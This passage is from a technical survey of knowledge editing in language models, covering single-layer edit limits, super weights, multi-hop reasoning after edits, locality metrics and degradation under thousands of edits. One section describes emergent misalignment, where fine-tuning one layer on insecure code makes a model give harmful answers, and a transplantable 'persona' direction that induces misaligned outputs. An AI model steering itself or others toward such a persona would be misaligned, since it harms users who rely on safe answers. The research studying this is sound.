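Both theorems describe the output of one layer, but the model's answer also depends on the nonlinear layers after it.

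Suppose two prompts have states of 0.2 and 0.8 before the edited block, and a later layer produces "Paris" whenever its input is above 1. Rescaling turns both states into the same number, so they have the same key. If an edit makes the block output 0.5 for both, the skip connection adds that output to the original states, giving 0.7 and 1.3. Only the second prompt then gets the answer "Paris".

Attention can also do this, by using a single vector written at "Needle" differently depending on whether the end of the prompt requires a city or a country. So an error at the edited layer may not lead to a wrong answer. The limit is strict only where the edit leaves the layer's outputs unchanged, as at $x=-1$ in the ReLU example. The later layers then receive the same inputs as before, so the answer cannot change.

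### Breaking a model with one number

A very small change to a single layer can have a large effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the down-projection of an early layer of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, about the level of guessing. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead reduced accuracy only to 69.2 percent.

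Such a number is called a super weight. It multiplies an input that is already unusually large, producing an enormous value in one dimension of the residual stream. Skip connections carry that value through the rest of the network at a constant size, whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shifts probability to common words such as "the". For "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent before the deletion, and afterwards its top choice was "the" with 9.0 percent. Restoring the large value without restoring the weight recovered only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

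Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, though accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. In five other models, they searched for super weights by size, found none whose removal mattered, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But searching by size may have missed them, since the super weight in Llama-7B is not the largest weight. Yu and colleagues look for spikes in activations instead.

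Deleting a super weight is a rank-one edit to one matrix, but it is consistent with both theorems because they concern edits that have to achieve a chosen result. Breaking a model doesn't require that precision, since almost any large disturbance will stop it from writing sensible text.

It also doesn't show where to write something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest.

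| What they trained | Trained weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7 |
| The largest weights | 100 | 25.3 |
| The largest weights | 4,096 | 26.3 |
| The largest weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 37,000 | 25.6 |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2 |
| Low-rank update (rank 8) of the down-projections | – | 68.7 |

Training the largest weights left the model no better than guessing, while training the same number of random ones improved it. Most of the weights in the second and third rows are not super weights in the original sense, because Yu and colleagues list only two for this model. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may be too high for weights that affect the model so strongly. Some small sets of weights can be trained successfully, since Syed repaired a looping model by training only 1,398 weights, chosen by their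 gradients.

### Triggering a behaviour and installing one

A model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws sometimes starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by training a LoRA adapter on a single transformer block. It tested four blocks at different depths, one at a time, with ranks of 4 and 32, and found that changing one layer could be enough to produce toxic or insecure output. An adapter on a whole block can change attention as well as the feed-forward matrices, so it can change more than an edit to one down-projection, but it leaves every other layer unchanged.

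A change to one layer can thus alter behaviour on a wide range of prompts. One explanation is that the adapter only has to trigger behaviour that later layers can already produce. For example, if later layers already produce hostile text when the activations contain some direction, an adapter in an early layer only has to add that direction.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They computed a "persona" direction, the average difference between a model's hidden states on misaligned and on acceptable answers. When they added it to a model with the same pretraining but without the harmful fine-tuning, that model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added random directions. Removing the direction from a fine-tuned model cut its misaligned answers from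 21 to 10 percent, so the direction accounts for part of the behaviour, but not all of it.

Limited changes may even make this route more likely. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time with low-rank adapters and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. They suggest that the existing persona is a shortcut that lowers the training loss, and that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the coding task without it. Their adapters covered all the linear layers, so the experiment tests the effect of capacity rather than the number of layers changed. The pattern also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment. Steering the model away from the persona during that training raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 percent.

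Installing something new is harder to define. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris creates a new link between a landmark and a city that the model already knew, and the model's later layers could already turn a representation of Paris into the word. The model had no such prior knowledge of the invented entities in Yao's test. Similarly, repairing models by editing them produced large gains where an edit removed an obstacle and small gains where the model lacked the skill. These results suggest that changing one layer can easily redirect knowledge and skills a model already has, but can rarely add new ones. This is not a strict rule, because fitting the last layer of the vision transformer took it from guessing to a perfect score on a new task.

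### What is proved and what is not

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| An edit to the down-projection cannot change the skip term of its layer | Theorem, if the key cannot reproduce $x$ linearly |
| An edit cannot reduce the error below the part of the target outside the span of the inputs | Theorem, for squared error at that layer with earlier weights fixed |
| A linear layer can return a chosen vector for any one prompt | Theorem, if the key is not zero |
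| The feed-forward output is 40 to 70 percent as long as the state after the block | Measurement in one model |
| Removing one weight can wreck a model | Measurement, repeated in several models |
| An adapter on one block can cause broad misbehaviour | Measurement in one model |
| Such adapters mostly activate something the model already has | Conjecture with partial support |
| A change to one middle layer cannot give a language model a new ability | Conjecture, and false for some networks and tasks |

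Neither theorem sets a limit on the answers a whole language model can give. Proving such a limit would require showing that the later layers cannot make up for what the edited layer fails to express, which is hard because those layers are nonlinear.

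## Whether the model reasons with an edited fact

Researchers mostly measure portability with two-step questions, in which the answer to the first step is the subject of the second. Answering "Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain?" requires finding the capital and then that city's mayor. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here Madrid, the bridge.

Edited models often state a new fact correctly but fail questions that require linking it to other facts in a chain. How often they fail depends on whether the edited fact comes first or last in the chain. ROME tends to fail in one case and fine-tuning in the other.

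### A two-step question, layer by layer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, used the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to follow such questions through the 28 layers of GPT-J. The signal for the bridge peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When a one-step question named the subject directly, no such peak came before the answer.

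They then suppressed the bridge's words in the hidden state at the last token. In layers 17 to 19, this made the final answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. The same test on feed-forward outputs found the effect in layers 17 to 21. The model therefore seems to retrieve the first fact at the subject's token in early layers, and the second at the last token in deeper feed-forward blocks.

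Suppose an edit to layers 3 to 8 changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. In the prompt "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the key for "Spain" enters the edited matrices, which write "Hartford", and later layers can retrieve Hartford's mayor. The prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the model has to infer the country first. The last token doesn't represent Spain until around layer 15, after the edited layers, so the deeper layers supply the old capital, Madrid.

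Later experiments support this order. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the representation of the bridge at the last token with that of another entity, for example replacing France with China in a question about a country's currency. The final answer changed to match in 85 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to estimate which connections between blocks mattered for 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model. Feed-forward blocks mattered most in layers 0 to 10, with another cluster in layers 17 to 22, and both attention and feed-forward blocks were important in layers 29 to 35. When the researchers tested all 720 attention heads one at a time, 54 had a clear effect. Of these, 14 mainly affected the bridge, or intermediate answer (median layer 23), 9 mainly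 affected the final answer (median layer 31), and 31 affected both. The two steps tend to happen in order, but they share many of the same attention heads.

### When the edited fact comes first or last

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction by editing layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, a variant of MEMIT. They used about 300 two-step questions that needed the edited fact in the first step and about 300 that needed it in the second. The edited model correctly answered 64.3 percent of the first group and 2.9 percent of the second. Before editing, with the original facts, it had correctly answered 50.6 percent and 41.7 percent.

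The gap was smaller on the usual 3,000 MQuAKE instances, many of which have longer chains or several edits. Accuracy was 12.1 percent for edits at the start of the chain and 6.5 percent for edits at the end. As predicted, though, edits at the end only slightly reduced how often the model gave the old answer, from 44.3 to 41.9 percent, while edits at the start reduced it from 38.4 to 23.6 percent.

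If depth is the cause, editing later layers should help when the edited fact is needed last. Yao and colleagues compared ROME in layer 5 with WISE, which adds an edited copy of a late feed-forward matrix and switches to it for relevant prompts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ROME at different layers of GPT-J, using 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it last. For comparison, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tunes three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA in every layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

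| Method and model | Layers changed | Edited fact first | Edited fact last | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | He and colleagues |
| ROME, GPT-J | 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | He and colleagues |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 5 | 16.7 | 7.8 | Yao and colleagues |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | one late layer | 49.9 | 67.4 | Yao and colleagues |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 10.6 | 8.3 | Yao and colleagues |
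| WISE, Qwen2.5 7B | one late layer | 8.3 | 33.6 | Yao and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, three models | all | 30 | 81–89 | Shi |

The GPT-J rows are the clearest evidence because they differ only in which layer is edited. WISE and ROME differ in more than depth, and ROME's two scores in Qwen2.5 are close.

Even when ROME edited layer 20, the model answered only 10 percent of the questions that used the edited fact last. He and colleagues trace this to the keys. Across 500 MQuAKE instances, the cosine similarity between a subject's key in the original prompt and in a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. A late edit therefore often has no effect when the wording changes. After an edit to layer 20, GPT-J gave the new fact for only about 30 percent of rephrased one-step questions.

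Fine-tuning does well when the edited fact comes last because the correct answer is the word that training made more probable. When the edited fact comes first, the new object is only the bridge to the answer, and fine-tuning does much worse even though it changes every layer.

Shi looked for the reason in the hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase, such as "the country she is a citizen of" after an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan. In Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning did not bring this state closer to the original model's state for the word "Japan". At layer 24, the relative squared distance between them was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it. When Shi replaced the phrase's state with the original model's state for "Japan", the accuracy of models edited by fine-tuning methods rose from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent. The later layers could still carry out the second step, but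 fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" without making the phrase represent Japan.

### Copying the fact, or editing deeper layers

He and colleagues propose a remedy, Redundant Editing, which writes the same fact into several layers. They run ROME separately for each of these layers, starting from the original model each time, and then combine the edited matrices in one model. Writing the fact into layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 raised accuracy from 3.9 to 39.8 percent when the edited fact came last, but lowered it from 28.3 to 23.3 percent when it came first.

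The gain may not come from reasoning, because six copies also make the model favour the new object where it is wrong. On 100 CounterFact records, the correct object was more probable than the new one in 76.3 percent of prompts about neighbouring subjects with one copy, but in only 17.0 percent with six. When the edited fact comes last, the new object is the correct answer, so a model that produces it almost everywhere will get many of these questions right without any reasoning. When the edited fact comes first, the new object is not the final answer, yet with six copies it displaced the correct one in 55.8 percent of the cases that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 29.8 percent for one copy in layer 5.

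Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, is more selective. It first edits layers 3 to 8 in the usual way, then uses two-step prompts, such as the one about Barcelona, to edit layers 16 to 20 at the last token. On a subset of MQuAKE, this raised multi-step accuracy from 15.9 to 28.4 percent but lowered the score for neighbouring subjects from 78.6 to 69.9 percent.

Both the deeper layers and the two-step prompts were necessary in the second edit. Accuracy was 17.7 percent when the researchers edited the deeper layers with one-step prompts, and 15.1 percent when they edited only the early layers with two-step prompts. This is good evidence that depth matters. However, IFMET needs additional facts that lead to the edited subject, and its prompts use the same kinds of relation as the test questions, so the gain could be smaller for relations the prompts don't cover.

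### Training the model to use the fact

CaKE generates exercises that require the new fact and trains the model on them with LoRA. If the new fact is a person's citizenship, one exercise describes a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page where the person's country appears. In another, three people wear different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises can make the model use the new fact without revealing answers to the test.

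After editing with CaKE, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57.1 percent of multi-step questions in a revised version of MQuAKE, compared with 24.6 percent after LoRA training on the plain facts, 15.5 percent after ROME and 8.5 percent after AlphaEdit. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

Shi's tests cast doubt on both CaKE's gain and how little it harms the model's other knowledge. When ordinary fine-tuning also used six paraphrases of each fact, it scored 71 percent on two-step questions in Qwen2.5 7B, close to CaKE's 75 percent. On 213 questions where the edited fact was the first step, CaKE scored 27 to 34 percent across three models, no better than fine-tuning's 30 percent. CaKE's advantage was limited to questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. CaKE also preserved only 25 to 39 percent of the model's correct answers about other subjects with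 the same relation, a loss that general benchmarks don't measure.

### Editing a circuit

Zhao and colleagues restrict training to the parts of the network that a multi-step question uses. Their method, MCircKE, runs the model on a question and on a matching one about a different subject. It scores each connection between blocks by how much that connection contributes to the difference in the answers. The highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) form a circuit, and the method uses LoRA to train only the modules in it.

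| Model | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | 9.8 | 23.2 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 46.2 |

These are percentages of multi-step questions answered correctly, from a set of 3,000 edits. In a separate comparison on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7 percent, training everything 39.3, training only the feed-forward blocks 26.0, and training random connections 15.1. The model trained on random connections also learned only 26.4 percent of the edited facts themselves, so its low score is partly because it hadn't learned enough of them, rather than because it lacked a route for reasoning.

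MCircKE trains only on the plain fact, but it finds the circuit by running a multi-step prompt built from the same chain of facts as the test question. An editor who doesn't know what users will ask can't do this. Circuits for different questions overlap much more than they would by chance, so a shared circuit might work, but Zhao and colleagues leave that for future research. They reported changes of only 0.10 and 0.24 points on two general benchmarks and did not test neighbouring facts.

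### Writing the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that makes the bridge phrase resemble the new object:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o^*)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o^*)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's state at layer $t$ after a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. $e_t(o^*)$ is the original model's state at that layer after "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, $t$ is 24. A second term keeps the model's state after the same phrase unchanged for three other people. LEGIBLE does not train on multi-step questions.

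On the 213 questions where the edited fact comes first in the chain, LEGIBLE scored 71 percent in Qwen2.5, 62 percent in Llama 3 8B and 63 percent in Qwen3 8B. The unedited models scored 54, 51 and 52 percent on the same chains with their original facts. In Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE preserved 66 percent of correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. This is the best balance of the five remedies, although LEGIBLE still changes a third of those answers.

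### Reversed relations, aliases and logical consequences

An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome made GPT-2 write about the tower as a Roman landmark whenever the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt asked about a famous tower in Rome without naming it, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as if it had not been edited, because ROME writes facts in one direction only, here from the tower to its location.

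*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduces BAKE, a test set for whether an edited model can recall a fact in reverse, and reports that most editing methods fail seriously at this. Putting the fact in the prompt helped only somewhat. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that diffusion models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence instead of only reading left to right, also fail on reversed questions. It proposes writing a separate key for each side of the statement.

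A reversed question may also have no single correct answer. Many landmarks are in Rome, so an edit that places another one there does not make it *the* landmark in Rome. The edit also does not determine what "the famous tower in Paris" should now refer to. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes editing as a case of belief revision, the problem of deciding which other beliefs to change after accepting a new one. This problem has no simple general solution.

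*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests a wider range of consequences with RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, then Prince should become that person's sibling. The model should use the new fact when someone asks for the professions of Prince's siblings, or for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should also include the new sibling when a question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson", keep his other siblings, and leave his mother unchanged.

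Three editing methods, applied to five models, could change the fact itself but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models got the consequences right more often, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. Later papers differ on which kind of test is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst performance on two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest category, which includes inferring that B is A's sibling from the fact that A is B's sibling.

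An edit can also fail when a prompt uses an alias for the subject, though this is easier to fix in principle. The alias consists of different tokens, and if its key differs too much from the edited one, the edit has little effect. An editor can write the fact again under each known alias, but can't list every description that might refer to the subject.

### Letting the model write out the steps

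Most of these tests require an immediate answer. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues instead asked edited models two-step questions as an ordinary chatbot user would, and let them answer freely. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it used the new fact, and its scores closely agreed with human ratings.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
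| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

After Qwen3.5 was edited with ROME, 56.7 percent of its answers received the top score and 24.2 percent received zero, so the model usually used the new fact either fully or not at all. In 81.3 percent of correct answers, it wrote out the first step before the second, compared with 75 percent before editing. Once the answer to the first step (the bridge) is in the text, the model only has to answer a one-step question about a named subject.

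Writing out the steps should also help when the edited fact comes last in the chain. A model that first writes "Barcelona is in Spain" then has "Spain" in its input, where an early-layer edit can respond to it. Ye and colleagues' test doesn't cover this case, because the new object is never the final answer to its questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, prompting GPT-J to reason in steps raised PMET's accuracy on edits at the end of the chain only from 6.5 to 11.9 percent, but GPT-J is an old and much weaker model. The added context in a longer answer can also bring back the old answer. The next section covers further problems with models trained to reason at length.

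Ye and colleagues also argue that an edit cannot guarantee correct immediate answers. The edit specifies the model's answer to one prompt, but infinitely many models give that answer and differ on every multi-step question. The result therefore depends on which of these models the editing method reaches. For example, lowering the learning rate in MEMIT's search from 0.5 to 0.01, without changing the edited layers, made the model less likely to answer unrelated questions about the subject with the new object.

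The argument explains why fitting a statement is not enough, but it doesn't show that correct immediate answers are impossible. LEGIBLE gets many of them right by adding a requirement for the bridge phrase.

### How much of the failure comes from the edit's location

For ROME and its successors, the location of the edit explains most of the failure when the edited fact comes last. PMET scores 2.9 percent, while the same model scored 41.7 percent with its original facts, and only editing deeper layers together with using suitable prompts improved the result substantially without ruining neighbouring answers. Location explains much less of the failure when the edited fact comes first, because fine-tuning changes every layer and still scores about 30 percent. LEGIBLE doubles that score by using the same kind of training with a different objective.

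Some of the failure would remain with any edit, because unedited models also struggle to combine facts they know. Yao and colleagues examined questions that Llama 3 8B answered wrongly despite knowing both facts. In the hardest group, they detected the bridge at the last token in only 17.7 percent of cases, and it first appeared at layer 21 on average. For questions the model answered correctly, they detected it in 67.8 percent of cases, and it first appeared at layer 13 on average.

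Shi's replacement experiment gives a rough ceiling on how accurate these models can be when they have a nearly ideal bridge but must answer immediately. With the state for the correct bridge inserted, unedited Qwen2.5 7B answered 68 percent of fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 57 percent and Qwen3 8B answered 58 percent.

Putting the fact in the prompt gave the best results on RippleEdits, but Cohen and colleagues still saw much room for improvement. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that both weight edits and facts in the prompt usually changed the model's answer about the fact itself but did much worse on multi-step questions, and that the gap was larger in smaller models.

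Model size makes a large difference even with simple training. After Yao and colleagues used LoRA to teach plain facts to Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 66.0 percent of multi-step questions about real changes in the world, and the 70-billion-parameter model 90.6 percent. With invented facts, the scores were 24.6 and 50.2 percent.

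## What edits damage, and how long they last

Tests of edited models often make an edit look more successful and less damaging than it was. Two groups measured these errors by changing how they scored the models.

### How scoring hides failures

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues reported an average success rate of 38.5 percent. They also introduced their realistic conditions one at a time, using 3,000 real questions and starting from the unedited Llama 3 8B for each one. Each row of the table shows the success rate, in percent, after adding one change to those in the rows above.

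| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to the answer's length, credit for each matching token | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

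Free generation lowered ROME's score by 8 points, but letting the model end its own output lowered it by 23, because many edited models keep writing after the right answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure.

Locality scores are also flawed, because they barely respond to damage. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch, repeating this with five values of $\lambda$, the constant that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old keys. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the average change in the protected values at layer 7 grew about 2,000-fold. The usual score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent, while the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction stayed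 the same fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent.

On ZsRE, editing even improved the usual score. The unedited model matched 38.5 percent of the answer tokens for unrelated questions, and the model edited with the standard $\lambda$ matched 43.4 percent, although editing had changed its top prediction on more than half of those questions. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods by the usual locality scores, the rankings on the two test sets had an average correlation of 0.10. With measures that compare the model before and after editing, the correlation was 0.82. These measures use only the first token after the question, and a change in that token can be harmless, for instance if the model now begins its answer with "The".

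### Collapse under thousands of edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited models one fact at a time and tested their general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading along the way. Most methods preserved these abilities for fewer than 20 edits, though PMET, a variant of MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly, as did larger models edited with ROME.

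Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that six methods had an average success rate of 9.3 percent after 1,000 single edits. Fine-tuning reached 40.5 percent, while the other five methods averaged about 3 percent.

AlphaEdit raised the limit to a few thousand edits in Llama models. Liu and colleagues saw a failure after about 2,000 single edits, and *HoReN* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit's overall score in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000. *MEMOIR* (2025) gives results for 7,000 ZsRE edits in Llama 3, shown here in percent.

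| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WISE | 59 | 57 | 100 |
| GRACE | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| MEMOIR | 92 | 85 | 99 |

The last three methods store edits in an added memory and leave the original weights unchanged, so their locality is nearly perfect. GRACE reproduces its edits well but often fails on paraphrases. HoReN, another memory method, kept reliability above 99 percent and generalization above 91 percent through 50,000 edits, but its locality fell from 100 to 89 percent.

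Some newer methods that change the original weights can also make many more edits before the model degrades. *BetaEdit* (2026) extends null-space editing with stronger protection for earlier edits and reports that the model stays usable after 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores close to the unedited model's on most general tests after 10,000 edits, whereas other methods' scores had dropped sharply after 5,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the ability of RLEdit and UltraEdit to handle many edits to a normalization step they share. With this step, early edits made later ones more stable.

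The developers of new methods ran most of these tests. A method that stays stable over a long sequence of edits may still change unrelated answers. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025), which introduced RLEdit, reports stable performance beyond 10,000 edits. But in Liu and colleagues' locality comparison, which applied 2,000 edits together, RLEdit changed the model's top prediction on more than 97 percent of unrelated prompts. That setup may not have suited RLEdit, since only 57.8 percent of its CounterFact edits succeeded.

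### Do edits do their damage in weak directions?

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric reason why small edits can do so much harm. A layer's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A change that is negligible in a direction where they vary a lot can be many times larger than the usual signal in a direction where they vary little.

To measure this, they collect the hidden states for $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and apply singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions $u_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of a state along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes the state by $\Delta h$, the change along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^{\top}\Delta h$, and its relative size is

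$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, and two directions have singular values of 500 and 0.5. Typical states then have a size of 5 along the strong direction and 0.005 along the weak one. An edit that adds 0.05 along both has $R = 0.01$ along the strong direction and $R = 10$ along the weak one.

The argument makes three assumptions:

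1. The hidden states have a long tail of very weak directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse.
2. A single edit changes the weights so little that a first-order approximation describes its effect.
3. The directions $u_k$ stay nearly the same over a short run of edits.

In the worst case, every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, and $R$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the pushes had random signs, $R$ would grow only with the square root of that number.

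Measurements partly support the assumptions. In seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was between 4 million and 128 million times the smallest, though the smallest values are so tiny that they may partly reflect rounding errors. By Ren and colleagues' measure of effective rank, layers 5 to 25 used more than three-quarters of their 4,096 dimensions, so they had not collapsed much. The third assumption fails over long sequences because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that this drift makes the damage worse than their formula predicts, but by then the formula no longer describes what happens.

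A large $R$ also does not prove that the model will answer badly, so Ren and colleagues correlated the median $R$ with scores at different points in a sequence of edits. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.77* | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.86* | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
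| Locality | −0.91* | −0.73* | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86* | −0.81* | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The results for ROME and MEMIT fit the theory, but distortion and failure both tend to grow as edits accumulate, so many other measures of change would probably correlate with the scores too. AlphaEdit shows no significant correlation, but its scores were fairly stable over the sequence, so there was little variation for $R$ to explain.

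### Or in strong ones?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the damage to the strong directions instead. They decomposed the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B and kept only the strongest components, which make up 5 percent of the summed singular values. The model still retained 62.6 percent of its original performance on language-understanding tests. They then added noise of the same total size to different groups of directions. The noise badly harmed the model when added to the strongest groups but had almost no effect when added to the weakest.

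This test makes it less likely that disturbances in weak directions cause the damage. It does not directly refute Ren and colleagues, because their directions come from hidden states, not weights. The test is also biased because each group has the same sum of singular values, so the strongest groups contain fewer directions and each of those directions receives more noise.

Zhang and colleagues next used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into the model, in 20 rounds of 100. By the last round the model had almost completely collapsed, and its strongest directions had rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. But performance began to fall rapidly after round 10, while the overall similarity of the strong part of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15, so it is unclear from the timing whether the rotation caused the collapse.

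Their method, REVIVE, provides better evidence because it intervenes. It writes each weight change in terms of the original matrix's singular directions, and deletes every part that reads from or writes to the strongest $k$:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}.$$

After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, MEMIT with REVIVE succeeded on 83.45 percent of the edited prompts, while MEMIT alone degraded rapidly. But deleting parts of every change also makes the changes smaller, and this alone could help. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that the edited matrix grows disproportionately over a long sequence of edits, so the edited layers contribute much more to the output than they should. When they limited this growth and stopped each search for a target earlier,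 they made 10,000 edits without a loss on general tasks. Size, strong directions and weak directions could all contribute to the damage, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

### AlphaEdit, reasoning models and retrieval

The accuracy tests by Ren and colleagues do not depend on their theory. The researchers let the models generate freely and had another language model judge the answers. After the full sequence of ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEND scored near zero on every measure. AlphaEdit scored 69.49 percent for reliability, 55.50 for generalization, 8.38 for locality and 8.58 for portability.

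Their locality formula compares the edited model with the original, so an unedited model should score 100 percent, but their unedited reasoning model scores only 15.5. The test must therefore compare the model's answers with a fixed answer key, the practice that Liu and colleagues criticise. So AlphaEdit's score of 8.38 does not mean that it changed more than 90 percent of unrelated answers.

The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives its scores on ZsRE in percent. The first column gives reliability after one edit, and the other columns give all four measures after a sequence of edits. SCR is the retrieval system that adds stored facts to the prompt.

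| Method | Reliability, one edit | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

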